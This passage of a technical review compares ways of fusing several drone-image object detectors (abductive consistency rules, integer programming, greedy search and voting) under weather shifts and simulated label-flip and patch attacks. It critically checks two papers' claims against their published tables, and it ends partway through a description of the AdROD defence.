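The benefit varies between detectors. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, applied such rules to six detectors, each trained on simulated aerial images with a different kind of weather. One cue is whether the colours inside a box are green, and another is whether a pedestrian overlaps a vehicle. On one mixed-weather test set, the rules raised the precision of the detector trained in clear weather from 0.35 to 0.62, while its recall fell from 0.27 to 0.25. The detector trained on snow gained 0.02 in precision and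 lost 0.05 in recall. The rules had no measurable effect on the detectors trained on rain, fog and falling leaves.

Such a filter can only remove detections, so it cannot recover objects that the detector missed or the filter removed by mistake. The 2025 paper starts from the hypothesis that other detectors can find some of those objects.

### Replacing hand-written cues with prototypes

The 2025 version relied on hand-written cues. One checks whether the centre of a pedestrian's box lies on a street, and another whether a box is much larger or smaller than usual for its class. The first requires a map of which pixels are street, which may not exist for a disaster area. These cues also treat all detectors alike, so they can't account for one detector being unreliable in a situation where another does well.

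Some earlier work had already moved away from hand-written cues. *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (2024) studies models that give each item a broad label and a narrow one, and uses predictions at one level as cues for errors at the other. The four classes in the drone images have no such levels.

In 2026, Leiva and colleagues derived the cues from embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, 1,024 in their detectors, that the network computes for each detection just before it decides on a label. Objects that look alike to the network tend to have similar embeddings. The method works as follows for each member:

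1. Collect the embeddings of the member's training detections of one class and divide them into three clusters with an algorithm called k-means. It assigns each embedding to the nearest of three centres, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats.
2. Store the three centres as prototypes of the class. Having several prototypes allows for differences within a class, such as vehicles seen from different angles.
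3. When a new detection arrives, measure the distance from its embedding to every prototype of every class. With four classes, that makes 12 distances.
4. Give the distances to a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees, which estimates the probability that the detection is wrong. Each member has a separate forest for each class.
5. Turn the estimate into possible cues of the form "the error probability is at least τ", with a range of values for τ, and let the rule learner choose among them.

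The forests learn from the training detections. A detection counts as an error if no marked object of the same class overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5. In step 5, any detection that passes a high value of τ also passes a lower one, so the chosen cues are equivalent to a single threshold. A larger ε lowers that threshold and flags more detections.

Suppose a member's embeddings have two numbers each, with prototypes for "vehicle" at (1, 1), (2, 5) and (6, 1), and for "nature" at (7, 6), (8, 8) and (5, 7). The member labels a new object "vehicle" but embeds it at (7, 5). Its distances are 7.2, 5.0 and 4.1 to the vehicle prototypes, and 1.0, 3.2 and 2.8 to the nature prototypes. The network's embedding puts the object closer to vegetation than to any vehicle in its training images, so the forest would probably assign a high chance of error.

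The idea of storing several reference vectors per class comes from *LVP-CLIP* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which uses them to help a classifier learn new tasks one after another. That classifier chooses a label by comparing an image with the stored vectors. Leiva and colleagues let the detector choose the label and use the distances to the stored vectors only to judge whether that label is wrong.

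Averaged across the six detectors and 15 test sets, 74 per cent of the resulting flags were right, but they caught only 19 per cent of the errors. Hand-written cues led to almost the same final accuracy, although the two methods mostly flagged different detections. On one test set, both methods flagged 405 detections, the prototypes alone flagged 3,347 and the hand-written cues alone flagged 4,921. Removing everything that either method flagged made the final result slightly worse, because it discarded too many correct detections.

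How well prototypes expose an attack depends on where the attacker intervenes. If the attacker changes a label from "stop sign" to "umbrella" after the detector has finished, the embedding still represents a stop sign and should lie far from the umbrella prototypes. In a test with one detector for colour images and one for infrared, the filter flagged labels that the simulated attacker had changed, although it had learned only from unattacked images.

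A printed patch could be harder to catch. The detector computes the label from the embedding, so a patch that changes the label normally has to change the embedding first. The altered embedding may lie close to the umbrella prototypes, in which case the report would look normal. Leiva and colleagues tested changed labels but not patches.

### Accepting a member for a whole class

The next part of the rule decides which members to trust. The statement accept(member, class) means that the system trusts what this member reports as that class. A second statement turns trusted reports into labels:

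assign(class, object) if some member gives the object that class, no error rule flags the report, and accept(member, class) holds

A third statement forbids giving the same object two different labels. This part of the rule uses no other knowledge about the world, and the statement holds in any scene.

The rule chooses the explanation that assigns the most labels and stays within the conflict budget. Leiva and colleagues reason that trained detectors are usually right, so an explanation is more plausible if it rejects fewer of their reports. Assigning more labels also favours recall. However, the total counts each pairing of an object with a label only once, so agreement between detectors does not increase it. If five detectors call an object an umbrella, the total rises by one, just as it would if only one did.

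The system accepts or rejects a member's whole output for a class. It cannot reject one of a member's umbrella detections and keep the rest, unless an error rule has removed that one. In the 2026 tests, a single problem covered an entire test set, with between 1,300 and 6,700 detected objects, so one decision could affect many detections. This approach suits an ensemble in which a backdoor has made one member unreliable for one class. If a patch fools a member on a single sign, rejecting the member's output for the whole class may do more harm than the patch did.

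A member that reports nothing does not create a conflict, so if the members never disagree about a label, the rule keeps every report that the filters let through, as the affirmative rule does. It is then equally vulnerable to invented objects, except those the error rules flag.

In their tests, Leiva and colleagues matched the members' boxes to objects that people had marked, mostly requiring an IoU above 0.9 in 2025 and at least 0.5 in 2026. A system in use has no marked objects, so it must match the boxes to one another.

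### The integer program

The program represents the choices with four kinds of variable, each of which is 0 or 1. In these, m stands for a member, c for a class and o for an object:

- A(c, o) is 1 if object o gets label c.
- R(m, c) is 1 if the program rejects member m's output for class c.
- U(m, c, o) is 1 if the program uses member m's report that object o belongs to class c.
- K(c, c′, o) is 1 if object o has both label c and label c′.

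There is also a fixed number, p(m, c, o), which is 1 if the member made that report and no error rule flagged it, and 0 otherwise. The solver makes the sum of all A(c, o) as large as possible under these constraints:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U(m, c, o) ≤ 1 − R(m, c) | The program cannot use reports from a rejected output |
| U(m, c, o) × p(m, c, o) ≤ A(c, o) | If the program uses a report, the object gets that label |
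| A(c, o) ≤ sum over m of U(m, c, o) × p(m, c, o) | A label needs at least one report that the program uses |
| A(c, o) + A(c′, o) − 1 ≤ K(c, c′, o) | Two labels on one object count as a conflict |
| Sum over c of A(c, o) ≥ 1 | Every object gets at least one label |
| Sum of all K(c, c′, o) ≤ limit | The number of conflicts stays within the budget |

The limit in the last row is δ in the 2025 paper and δ times the total number of assigned labels in the 2026 paper. For 1,000 objects and δ = 0.1, the 2026 formula lets 111 objects have two labels each, since 111 conflicts among 1,111 labels is just under 10 per cent. The 2025 formula allows no conflicts, because the number of conflicts must be a whole number no greater than 0.1. Even at δ = 1, the highest value the researchers tried, it allows only one conflict among all the objects.

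The 2025 formula may not match the software that produced the results. The paper's text describes inconsistency as a normalised quantity, and on one test set the software did best with δ between 0.1 and 0.3. Under the printed formula, every δ below 1 would have the same effect, so the software probably used a proportion.

Because every extra label raises the total, the solver uses as much of the budget as it can. Raising δ therefore adds second labels to objects on which members disagree, wherever the reports allow it. Three labels on one object make three conflicting pairs but add only two extra labels, so the solver tends to give many objects two labels rather than give a few objects three.

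The first constraint is looser than the logic behind it. It prevents the program from using a rejected output, but does not force it to use every report from an accepted one. As printed, it would let the program accept a member's umbrella detections but ignore one of them. Replacing "≤" with "=" would make acceptance apply to the whole class, as the logic requires.

That change could leave the program without a solution, because every object must get a label. Suppose δ is 0 and two members contradict each other on one object, so the program must reject one of their outputs. If each output also contains an object that no other member labels, rejecting either one leaves an object unlabelled. An object whose reports have all been flagged causes the same problem with either version of the constraint, so the system has to leave it out.

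### The greedy search and the tie-breaker

Leiva and colleagues also provide a faster method that makes one decision at a time. It does not always find the largest set, and it does not require every object to have a label. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of labelled objects.
2. Take one member and one class, and filter the member's reports of that class at several levels of ε.
3. Discard any filtered version that would push the list's conflicts over the budget.
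4. From the remaining versions, add the one that makes the list longest. If none makes it longer, add nothing.
5. Go on to the next member and class, without revisiting earlier decisions.

With six members, four classes and the eleven levels of ε used in 2025, this takes 264 checks. Step 4 favours the least strict filter that fits the budget, since it removes the fewest reports, so the search uses stricter filtering only where a conflict requires it. If a member falsely reports an object that no other member reports, the search may keep that report even though a stricter filter would have flagged it.

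Either method can leave an object with more than one label if δ is above zero. The tie-breaker then keeps the label from the member with the highest confidence. In the 2025 tests, the tie-breaker improved the results of the greedy search but did not change those of the integer program, which suggests that the integer program left few conflicts.

### A case worked by hand

This example has three members, three stop signs and two classes, "stop sign" and "umbrella". A patch on the first sign fools members B and C. Each member misses at least one of the other signs, and no error rule flags anything. The numbers are confidences.

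| Object | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign 1 | Stop sign, 0.88 | Umbrella, 0.93 | Umbrella, 0.90 |
| Sign 2 | Nothing | Stop sign, 0.85 | Stop sign, 0.80 |
| Sign 3 | Stop sign, 0.75 | Nothing | Nothing |

A plurality vote labels sign 1 an umbrella, by two votes to one, and gets the other two signs right.

The abduction rule has to decide whether to accept five outputs: the stop signs of all three members and the umbrellas of B and C. Rejecting B's and C's stop signs gains nothing, because these reports don't contradict any others. That leaves three choices worth comparing, if acceptance applies to the whole class:

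| Choice | Sign 1 | Sign 2 | Sign 3 | Labels | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the umbrellas of B and C | Stop sign | Stop sign | Stop sign | 3 | 0 |
| Reject the stop signs of A | Umbrella | Stop sign | None | 2 | 0 |
| Accept everything | Both | Stop sign | Stop sign | 4 | 1 |

With δ = 0, the third choice is not allowed, and the first beats the second by three labels to two. The rule therefore labels sign 1 correctly, even though two of the three members mislabel it. It differs from plurality here because accepting the umbrella labels would mean rejecting all of A's stop signs, leaving sign 3 without a label.

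With the 2026 budget, accepting all four labels gives one conflict among four, or 0.25, so any δ below 0.25 gives the same result as δ = 0. From 0.25 upwards, the solver accepts all four because that set is larger than the conflict-free set of three. Sign 1 then has two labels, and the tie-breaker chooses "umbrella" because B's confidence of 0.93 is the highest. Raising the budget has changed the right answer back to the wrong one, this time because of the tie-breaker.

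The correct result at δ = 0 depends on rejecting whole outputs. Under the first constraint as printed, the program could accept A's stop signs, ignore A's report on sign 1 and still use A's report on sign 3. Sign 1 would then be labeled an umbrella, and the total would again be three labels without conflict. Because the two solutions would tie, the solver's answer could depend on details of the software.

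### When one correct detection can beat several wrong ones

At δ = 0, an object on which members disagree adds one label to the total whichever side's output is accepted. The result therefore depends on which other labels would be lost by rejecting each side's output. In the worked case, rejecting A's stop signs loses the label on sign 3, while rejecting B's and C's umbrellas loses no other labels. Three more members that called sign 1 an umbrella would not change the result, unless they also reported umbrellas elsewhere that no accepted output labelled.

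If A had not reported sign 3, both choices would give two labels, and the program would have no basis for choosing between them. If B and C had also found two real umbrellas that A missed, rejecting their umbrellas would cost two labels and save only one. The total would then favour labelling sign 1 an umbrella and leaving sign 3 out. (The requirement that every object gets a label would instead leave the program without a solution at δ = 0.)

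The error rules can also help a lone correct detection win. If they flag the umbrella reports of both B and C on sign 1, "stop sign" is the only label left at any budget. Flagging only B's report isn't enough at δ = 0.25, because C's confidence of 0.90 is still higher than A's 0.88. The rules must therefore catch every fooled detector that is more confident than the correct one, which is hard when they catch about a fifth of ordinary errors.

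A correct detection can also win through the tie-breaker if the budget allows both labels and the correct member is the most confident. An attacker who can set a member's confidence can prevent this, as in a plurality vote.

Nothing in this reasoning favours a lone detection because it is correct, so an attacker can use it too. Suppose the attacker controls member A, while B and C are honest:

| Object | Member A (fooled) | Member B | Member C |
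|---|---|---|---|
| Sign 1 | Umbrella | Stop sign | Stop sign |
| Sign 2 | Stop sign | Stop sign | Stop sign |
| Empty road | Umbrella | Nothing | Nothing |

With δ = 0, rejecting A's umbrellas leaves two labels, both correct. Rejecting the stop signs of B and C leaves three: an umbrella at sign 1, A's stop sign at sign 2, and an umbrella on the empty road. The rule accepts the larger set, so one fooled member overrules two that were not fooled. A quorum vote that requires two matching reports would label both signs correctly and drop the umbrella on the empty road. A plurality vote would also label both signs correctly but would keep that umbrella.

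Adding honest members does not solve the problem. If ten honest members reported the same two stop signs as B and C, the totals would still be two stop signs and three umbrellas. In a larger set of images, honest members would find some signs that A misses, so rejecting their stop signs would discard more detections. The attacker could offset this by inventing more umbrellas, as long as they passed the error rules. The accept step therefore has no equivalent of n ≥ 2k + 1, the bound on the number of fooled members that a quorum vote can withstand. Its protection against a member that invents objects depends on the filter.

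### Why the order of the greedy search matters

The greedy search never revisits a decision, so the outputs it processes first can exclude later ones. In the first worked case, with B and C fooled and δ = 0, suppose it takes the members in the order A, B, C. It adds A's stop signs at signs 1 and 3, then B's at sign 2. It rejects the umbrella detections from B and C because they would conflict with A's stop sign at sign 1. The result matches the integer program's best solution, with all three signs correct.

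In the order C, B, A, the search adds C's stop sign at sign 2 and C's umbrella at sign 1. B's reports add nothing new. A's stop sign at sign 1 conflicts with the umbrella, so the search rejects A's stop signs as a group. The wrong label at sign 1 therefore also removes sign 3 from the final list. A stricter filter might keep sign 3 if it flagged A's report on sign 1 but not the one on sign 3, because the search could then add the remaining report without a conflict.

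A budget above zero does not remove the effect. Suppose δ is 0.25 and the search considers B's umbrellas first, then A's stop signs, then B's stop signs. When it reaches A's output, adding it would give three labels with one conflict, a rate of 0.33, so the search rejects it. If the search had added B's stop sign first, adding A's output would have given four labels with one conflict, a rate of 0.25, which is within the budget.

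The greedy search can also do better than the integer program. When the attacker controls A and invents an umbrella, processing the detectors in the order B, C, A gives the correct result at δ = 0. The search adds the correct stop signs first and then rejects A's umbrellas because of the conflict at sign 1. In the order A, B, C, the attacker wins, as in the integer program. The order therefore ranks the detectors by trust, although the published procedure includes no rule for choosing it. An operator could put the detectors that are hardest to fool first, but a fooled detector at the front would gain the same advantage.

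## How the consistency rule compares with voting in tests

Leiva and colleagues compared the abduction rule with voting in both of their papers. In the 2025 tests, which had no attacker, the rule scored up to four times as high as a majority vote. In the 2026 tests, a plurality vote matched the rule on unattacked images, and the rule scored clearly higher only when an attacker changed many of the labels. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below for the integer program and the greedy search include the tie-breaker.

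### The 2025 test without an attacker

Ngu and colleagues collected images from a virtual drone flying over a simulated city with its camera pointing down, and labelled the pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction in them. They trained six DETR detectors on 1,000 images each. Five detectors each learned from images dominated by one condition (rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves), and the sixth learned from clear-weather images. On new images with the weather they were trained on, the detectors had F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.73. On the first mixed-weather test set, the clear-weather detector scored 0.31 and the other five scored 0.55 to 0.57.

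Leiva and colleagues expanded the three original mixed-weather sets to 15. The mildest sets have low levels of every weather effect, and the harshest combine all five effects at their strongest. The integer program had the highest F1 on every set and beat the best single detector by an average of 13.6 per cent in relative terms. On the first set it scored 0.58, against 0.28 for the majority vote. On one of the harshest sets it scored 0.21, against 0.18 for the best single detector and 0.05 for the majority vote.

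The majority vote had an F1 of 0.28 on the first set, half as much as its members, which needs an explanation. About 60 per cent of the detections from most members were right. If the same share of the vote's detections were right, its F1 would mean that it found only 18 per cent of the objects, although five of the six members each found more than half.

Strict box matching could cause such a drop, because it hurts a rule that needs several reports far more than one that accepts a single report. In 2025 a box mostly needed an IoU above 0.9 with a marked object to count as showing it. Suppose each of six members independently finds 55 per cent of objects. At least four of them then find a given object 44 per cent of the time. If stricter matching cuts each member's share to 40 per cent, that figure falls to 18 per cent, but at least one member still finds the object 95 per cent of the time.

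This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2025 paper describes its majority vote as choosing the most common class, which does not require four reports. The scoring may also have differed. A detector's accuracy is its correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, false detections and missed objects, which equals F1 / (2 − F1). The greedy search's scores on one set, an F1 of 0.61 and an accuracy of 0.44, fit this formula. The majority vote is the only method in the 2025 results whose F1 and accuracy do not.

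Unlike the vote, the abduction rule also had settings to adjust. The researchers tried eleven values of the conflict budget δ and eleven of the filter strictness ε, and appear to have reported results for the values that scored best on the test sets themselves. An operator in a new place would have to choose these values without knowing the correct detections.

### Why the lead disappeared in 2026

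In the second paper, Leiva and colleagues compared the rule with four kinds of vote on the same 15 weather mixtures. Without an attack, the average F1 was 0.636 for plurality and 0.632 for the integer program. With scores rounded to two decimals, plurality was ahead by 0.01 on five mixtures, behind by 0.01 on one and tied on nine.

| | 2025, first set | 2025, harsh set | 2026, first set | 2026, harsh set |
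|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.28 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Plurality vote | – | – | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Plurality with a quorum of four | – | – | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Integer program | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.34 |

Several things changed between the papers:

- **Detectors.** DETR with a convolutional backbone gave way to a plain vision transformer with the detection stage of Faster R-CNN.
- **Box matching.** The required IoU with a marked object fell from mostly above 0.9 to at least 0.5.
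- **Voting.** Four defined variants replaced the single majority vote.
- **Error cues.** Prototypes replaced the hand-written cues.

The researchers measured the effect of the error cues separately, and it was less than 0.002 in F1 on the sets they compared. They did not isolate the other changes, so the cause of the reversal remains unknown. The choice of vote matters, since the quorum version averaged 0.18 less than plain plurality in 2026. Running the 2026 voting rules on the 2025 detections would show how much of the old gap came from the vote.

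The second and third mixed test sets may have swapped names between the original results by Ngu and colleagues and those from 2026, which would make set-by-set comparisons unreliable. In the original results, the second set was by far the hardest, with a best F1 of 0.32, against 0.57 on the other two. In 2026, the third set was the hardest, at 0.46 for the best detector, and the second was the easiest, at 0.72.

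In the 2026 results, plurality voting beat the best single detector by about 16 per cent in relative terms, so a simple vote can produce a gain as large as the 2025 gain of 13.6 per cent over single detectors.

On unattacked images, no rule could have done much better than plurality or the abduction rule. Leiva and colleagues calculated the score of an ideal selector, which picks the right label whenever at least one member has reported it, and both rules came close to that score. Most of the remaining losses were objects that no member had labelled correctly.

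### The coordinated label flip

The 2026 attack changes the members' reports after detection. For each marked object, with probability p, it picks three of the six members at random and one wrong class, then makes all three report that class for the object. The researchers ran each attack with three random seeds. The table shows the average F1 over the 15 test sets.

| Method | p = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
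|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Greedy search | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Plurality | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Plurality, no tie-breaker | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Best single detector | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Plurality with a quorum of four | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

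At p = 0.9, the integer program scores 0.07 higher than plurality. Adding the tie-breaker to plurality raises its score by 0.10, more than switching to the integer program does. The tie-breaker adds about 0.015 to the greedy search and only 0.001 to the integer program, which leaves almost no objects with two labels.

The scores of single detectors suggest that the attack changed labels only in existing reports, which would mean that many attacked objects had fewer than three wrong votes. F1 is twice the number of correct detections divided by the sum of the number of detections and the number of objects, so changing a label affects only the number of correct detections. Each member is picked for half of the attacked objects, so at p = 0.9 it should lose 45 per cent of its F1. The members' average F1 was 0.48 without an attack, and a 45 per cent loss gives 0.26, which matches the published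 figure. If the attack had also created reports from members that had missed the object, the extra false detections would have lowered the score further.

### Why ties are so common

If all six members report an object correctly, flipping three of the reports always produces a tie. If some members missed the object, the result depends on how many of the correct reports the attacker happens to flip. The table is for the case where every report was correct before the attack.

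| Members reporting the object | Right label wins | Tie | Wrong label wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

A plurality vote without a tie-breaker gives no reliable answer for tied objects. With the tie-breaker, it takes the label of the most confident member. That member has an even chance of being fooled, because the program picks half of the members at random and, according to its description, changes only their labels. The tie-breaker therefore gets about half of the ties right, and plurality as a whole gets half of the attacked objects right in every row of the table.

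If plurality voting loses half of the attacked objects, its F1 under attack should be 0.636 × (1 − p/2), which gives 0.51 at p = 0.4, 0.38 at p = 0.8 and 0.35 at p = 0.9. These values match the published scores.

No other rule could do better by looking only at the votes and confidences for one object. The program is as likely to pick any three members as it is to pick the other three. Swapping the two groups swaps the right and wrong labels along with their votes and confidences, so a rule that is right in one case is wrong in the other.

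### Where the integer program's lead comes from

The integer program must therefore use some other information. Its F1 at p = 0.9 is 67 per cent of its score without an attack, which corresponds to getting roughly 63 per cent of the attacked objects right instead of 50. The same estimate for the greedy search is about 53 per cent.

The consistency rule's lead over voting probably comes from the error filter, which looks for labels that do not fit the detector's embedding of the object. The attack as described changes only the label, so reports with flipped labels should stand out, although confirming that the embeddings stay intact would require checking the code. A printed patch would normally change the embedding too, so the rule could lose much of its lead against a physical attack.

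The filter could produce this lead without catching many flips. Suppose an object has one correct report and one flipped report, and the filter flags flipped reports with probability r but never flags correct ones. If the right label has an even chance when the flip goes unflagged, it wins with probability r + (1 − r)/2, which reaches 63 per cent when r is 0.26. On ordinary errors, the filter's average recall was 0.19, ranging from 0.13 for the snow detector to 0.25 for the leaf and clear-weather detectors. The paper gives no separate recall for flipped labels, which could be easier to catch. However, when several detectors report the same wrong label, the filter may have to flag all of those reports.

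The filter may not fully explain the results. A filter with fixed settings should catch the same share of flips at any p, but by the same estimate, the integer program gets about 56 per cent of the attacked objects right at p = 0.4 and 63 per cent at p = 0.9. The increase may come from decisions that cover a whole class, or the researchers may have used different settings at different attack rates.

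The paper omits a simple comparison that could separate these explanations. Its attack results cover ten methods, but neither the integer program with its error rules switched off nor a plurality vote on reports that passed the filter. If filtered plurality also scored 0.42, the benefit would come from the filter, and an operator could do without the integer program.

### Two detectors for colour and infrared images

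Leiva and colleagues also tested the rule on DroneVehicle, a public collection of paired colour and infrared photographs of traffic taken from drones. They trained one detector on the colour images and another on the infrared images from 2,000 pairs. The test used 250 colour and 250 infrared images from different places. Both detectors processed every image, so one was always working on a kind of image it had not been trained on. On a drone with both cameras, each detector could instead process its own kind of image of the same scene.

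The attack changed the label given by one of the two detectors, chosen at random. In this test, detections that matched no marked object counted as errors.

| Method | F1, no attack | F1, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.680 | 0.367 |
| Plurality | 0.672 | 0.376 |
| Plurality, no tie-breaker | 0.672 | 0.16 |
| Both detectors must report the object | 0.644 | 0.360 |
| Integer program | 0.672 | 0.395 |
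| Greedy search | 0.672 | 0.410 |

Without an attack, the infrared detector alone did slightly better than every combination. The two detectors almost never disagreed about a class, so the abduction rule had almost no conflicts to resolve and matched plurality. Under attack, when both detectors reported an object, one label was always right and the other wrong. Plurality's score is again consistent with choosing between the labels at random, since 0.672 × 0.55 is 0.370. The abduction rule scored slightly higher than plurality, by 0.019 with the integer program and 0.034 with the greedy search.

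The faster method did better here, even though the integer program finds the largest set of labels that fits the budget. The largest set is not always the most accurate, as in the example of the umbrella on an empty road.

### Running times

The times below come from the six-detector test, on a server without a graphics card.

| | Greedy search | Integer program |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 1.9–19.7 seconds | 264–349 seconds |
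| Per object | 1.4–3.0 milliseconds | About 40–200 milliseconds |

Leiva and colleagues report that the integer program takes 5 milliseconds per object on the largest set, but this is inconsistent with their total running times. Even the shortest total, 264 seconds for 6,700 objects, works out to 39 milliseconds per object.

Most of the integer program's time reportedly goes to setting up the solver, which takes a fixed amount of time. A moving vehicle can't wait to collect a whole test set before identifying what is in front of it. Solving a separate problem for each frame would make each problem much smaller, but might mean repeating the setup every time. The greedy search is more realistic for live use, although it keeps little of the integer program's lead over plurality voting in the six-detector test.

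### Checking the summary against the results

The 2026 paper's description of its results is more favourable than its tables.

| Statement in the paper | Published results |
|---|---|
| The integer program's score has barely moved by p = 0.9 | It falls from 0.63 to 0.42, a loss of one third |
| Plurality has lost roughly 0.10–0.15 by p = 0.9 | It falls from 0.64 to 0.35, a loss of 0.29 |
| The integer program is best or tied on every set from p = 0.4 | The greedy search is 0.01 ahead on one set at p = 0.4 and on two at p = 0.6 |
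| The rule has strong wins on the unattacked weather images | The integer program scores 0.632 and plurality 0.636 |
| The attacker controls a minority of the members | Three of six is half |
| Problems of this size take seconds to solve | The integer program takes four to six minutes per test set |
| The two-detector test is the best case for the rule under attack | The integer program's lead over plurality is 0.02, against 0.07 with six detectors |

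At p = 0.4, the integer program beats plurality voting on 14 of the 15 sets and ties on the other. At p = 0.6 and above, it wins on all 15. The sets share the same detectors, simulator and form of attack, so these results are only weak evidence about other ensembles or attackers.

### What the test design leaves out

Because the researchers matched boxes to marked objects, two reports of the same object could never end up in separate groups. Their 2026 threshold also allowed pairings that ordinary matching would reject. Suppose two members draw boxes of the correct size, one a third of its width too far left and the other a third too far right. Each has an IoU of 0.5 with the marked box, so the test treats them as reports of the same object. Their IoU with each other is only 0.2, below the usual matching threshold of 0.5.

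In the six-detector test, Leiva and colleagues removed detections that matched no marked object. This favours any rule that accepts a report from a single detector, including plurality and the abduction rule. Without this step, the integer program would label some objects that don't exist. They list automatic removal of such detections as future work.

In the two-detector test, which counted false objects, requiring both detectors to report an object raised precision from 0.785 to 0.962. Its F1 was only 0.028 below plurality's, whereas the quorum version was 0.18 below in the six-detector test. The two tests differ in other ways too, so they give only a rough idea of how much penalizing false objects matters, but the ranking of the rules clearly depends on it.

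The test also covered only attacks on three of the six members. Under the bound n ≥ 2k + 1, a vote among six is guaranteed to withstand no more than two fooled members, so the test compares the rules only after voting has lost its guarantee. It doesn't show whether abduction is as safe as voting when one or two members are fooled. Abduction might be less safe, since a single fooled member can outweigh several honest ones.

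The tests also differ from most real attacks by drawing new members for every object, since a backdoor or an intruder would usually affect the same member repeatedly. That could help the abduction rule reject the member, but it would also let the attacker build up a large set of false labels. The published results do not show which effect would be stronger.

The attacker also flipped only the labels of real objects. The test did not cover attacks that hide objects, invent them or move their boxes, and the attacker did not try to get past the filter or exploit the conflict budget.

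### A test that would avoid these limits

A better test would attack the image before the detectors process it, so that any change to a label also passes through the embedding. The number of fooled members would then depend on the attack rather than on the experimenter's choice, and it could vary widely. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of printed patches against roadside pedestrian detectors, a patch made on YOLOv5 fooled YOLOv2 in 87 per cent of cases, but patches made on YOLO detectors fooled Faster R-CNN in only 4 to 30 per cent. Success also depended on the direction of transfer. Patches made on a DETR-type detector fooled YOLO detectors about 74 per cent of the time, while those made on YOLO detectors fooled the DETR-type detector in 16 to 62 per cent of cases.

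The ensemble should include detectors of different designs. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes earlier findings that attacks transfer readily among DETR variants but much less readily to convolutional detectors. All six members in the 2025 test were DETR detectors with the same backbone, and the six in the 2026 test also shared a design. A single image attack could fool most of the detectors in such an ensemble, leaving few correct reports for a fusion rule to select.

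Suitable attacks already exist. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* offers 94,000 images with 94 types of patch, made against 11 detectors. Its benchmark found that how accurately a defence locates patches poorly predicts how well it protects the detector, and the paper recommends measuring average precision on the attacked object. For colour and infrared images, *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) tested a patch on DroneVehicle itself. The patch was made against YOLOv8 and succeeded in 91 per cent of cases against a second detector and 59 per cent against a third. Those detectors take paired colour and infrared images, so researchers would have to adapt the attack for an ensemble with a separate detector for each camera.

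The procedure could then run as follows:

1. Choose δ, ε, the confidence thresholds and the quorum on validation images, and keep them fixed for the test.
2. Match the members' boxes with one another, and use the marked objects only for scoring.
3. Keep every false detection, and report missed, invented and mislabelled objects separately.
4. Group the results by the number of members actually fooled, from none to all six.
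5. Repeat the test with the same member fooled throughout, and with an attacker who knows the fusion rule.
6. Run plurality, a quorum vote and the integer program, each with and without the error filter.

Comparing the filtered and unfiltered versions in step 6 would show how much protection the filter provides. Comparing the three rules on the same filtered reports would then show whether abduction adds further protection.

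## Using disagreement as a sign of attack

AdROD, a defence for self-driving cars from August 2026, treats disagreement between members as evidence that an attacker is hiding a real object, whereas voting and abduction treat it as a conflict to settle. A patch that hides a stop sign from some members but not others makes their scores for that spot differ widely. When members wrongly report a sign where there is none, their scores tend to be more alike.

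AdROD assumes that the attacker prints or projects a pattern on or near a real object and cannot alter the image file. It counts an attack as successful in a frame if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or places its box badly.

### A new ensemble for every frame

An attacker can study a fixed ensemble and design a patch against it. AdROD makes this harder by using one trained YOLO detector to generate new ensemble members for every frame. Its main version generates ten at a time. The generator is a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. It turns each list of random numbers into a slightly different detector. A patch made against one generated detector therefore has to work on others that did not exist when the attacker designed it.

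A hypernetwork that outputs every weight of the detector would need 635 million parameters, about 88 times as many as the detector itself. AdROD keeps the trained weights and generates only a correction for each layer it changes:

new weights = trained weights + B × A

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. A layer with 256 × 256 weights has 65,536 numbers, but if B has four columns and A has four rows, together they contain only 2,048. This reduces the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters. Larger corrections, up to a width of 32, gave better accuracy on ordinary images but less resistance to attack, so the designers chose a width of four.

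The hypernetwork was trained on ordinary COCO images without patches. The training loss penalises both detection errors and correlation between the weights of different generated detectors. A stronger correlation penalty lowered the attack success rate at first, but the gain levelled off while accuracy kept falling.

### Shuffling the pixels

AdROD therefore also gives each member its own scrambled version of the image, using the same random numbers that generated the member's weights:

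1. Divide the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels.
2. Average the random numbers in groups to get 16 values, and rank them. The ranks give an order for the 16 pixels in a block.
3. Rearrange the red values in every block in that order. Use the same order shifted one place to the right for green, and one place to the left for blue.

With blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, for example, the averages for red might be 0.2, −0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, which rank 3, 1, 4 and 2 from lowest to highest. The ranks might be 2, 3, 1 and 4 for green, and 1, 4, 2 and 3 for blue.

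A block of 16 pixels can be shuffled in about 21 trillion ways. Shuffling within such small blocks leaves the shape of a stop sign visible but breaks up the fine detail of a patch, in a different way for each member. The hypernetwork has learned to produce weights that suit each shuffle. This training is essential, because shuffling the input of the unmodified detector reduced its mAP from 0.562 to 0.132 and made the attack more successful.

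The designers tested each part on COCO images of stop signs with SysAdv, a patch attack that accounts for the range of sign sizes a camera records on a real drive. They made the patch to fool the unmodified detector and combined the outputs of the generated members with the affirmative rule, which keeps any object that at least one member reports.

| Detectors | Attack success rate | mAP, no attack |
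|---|---|---|
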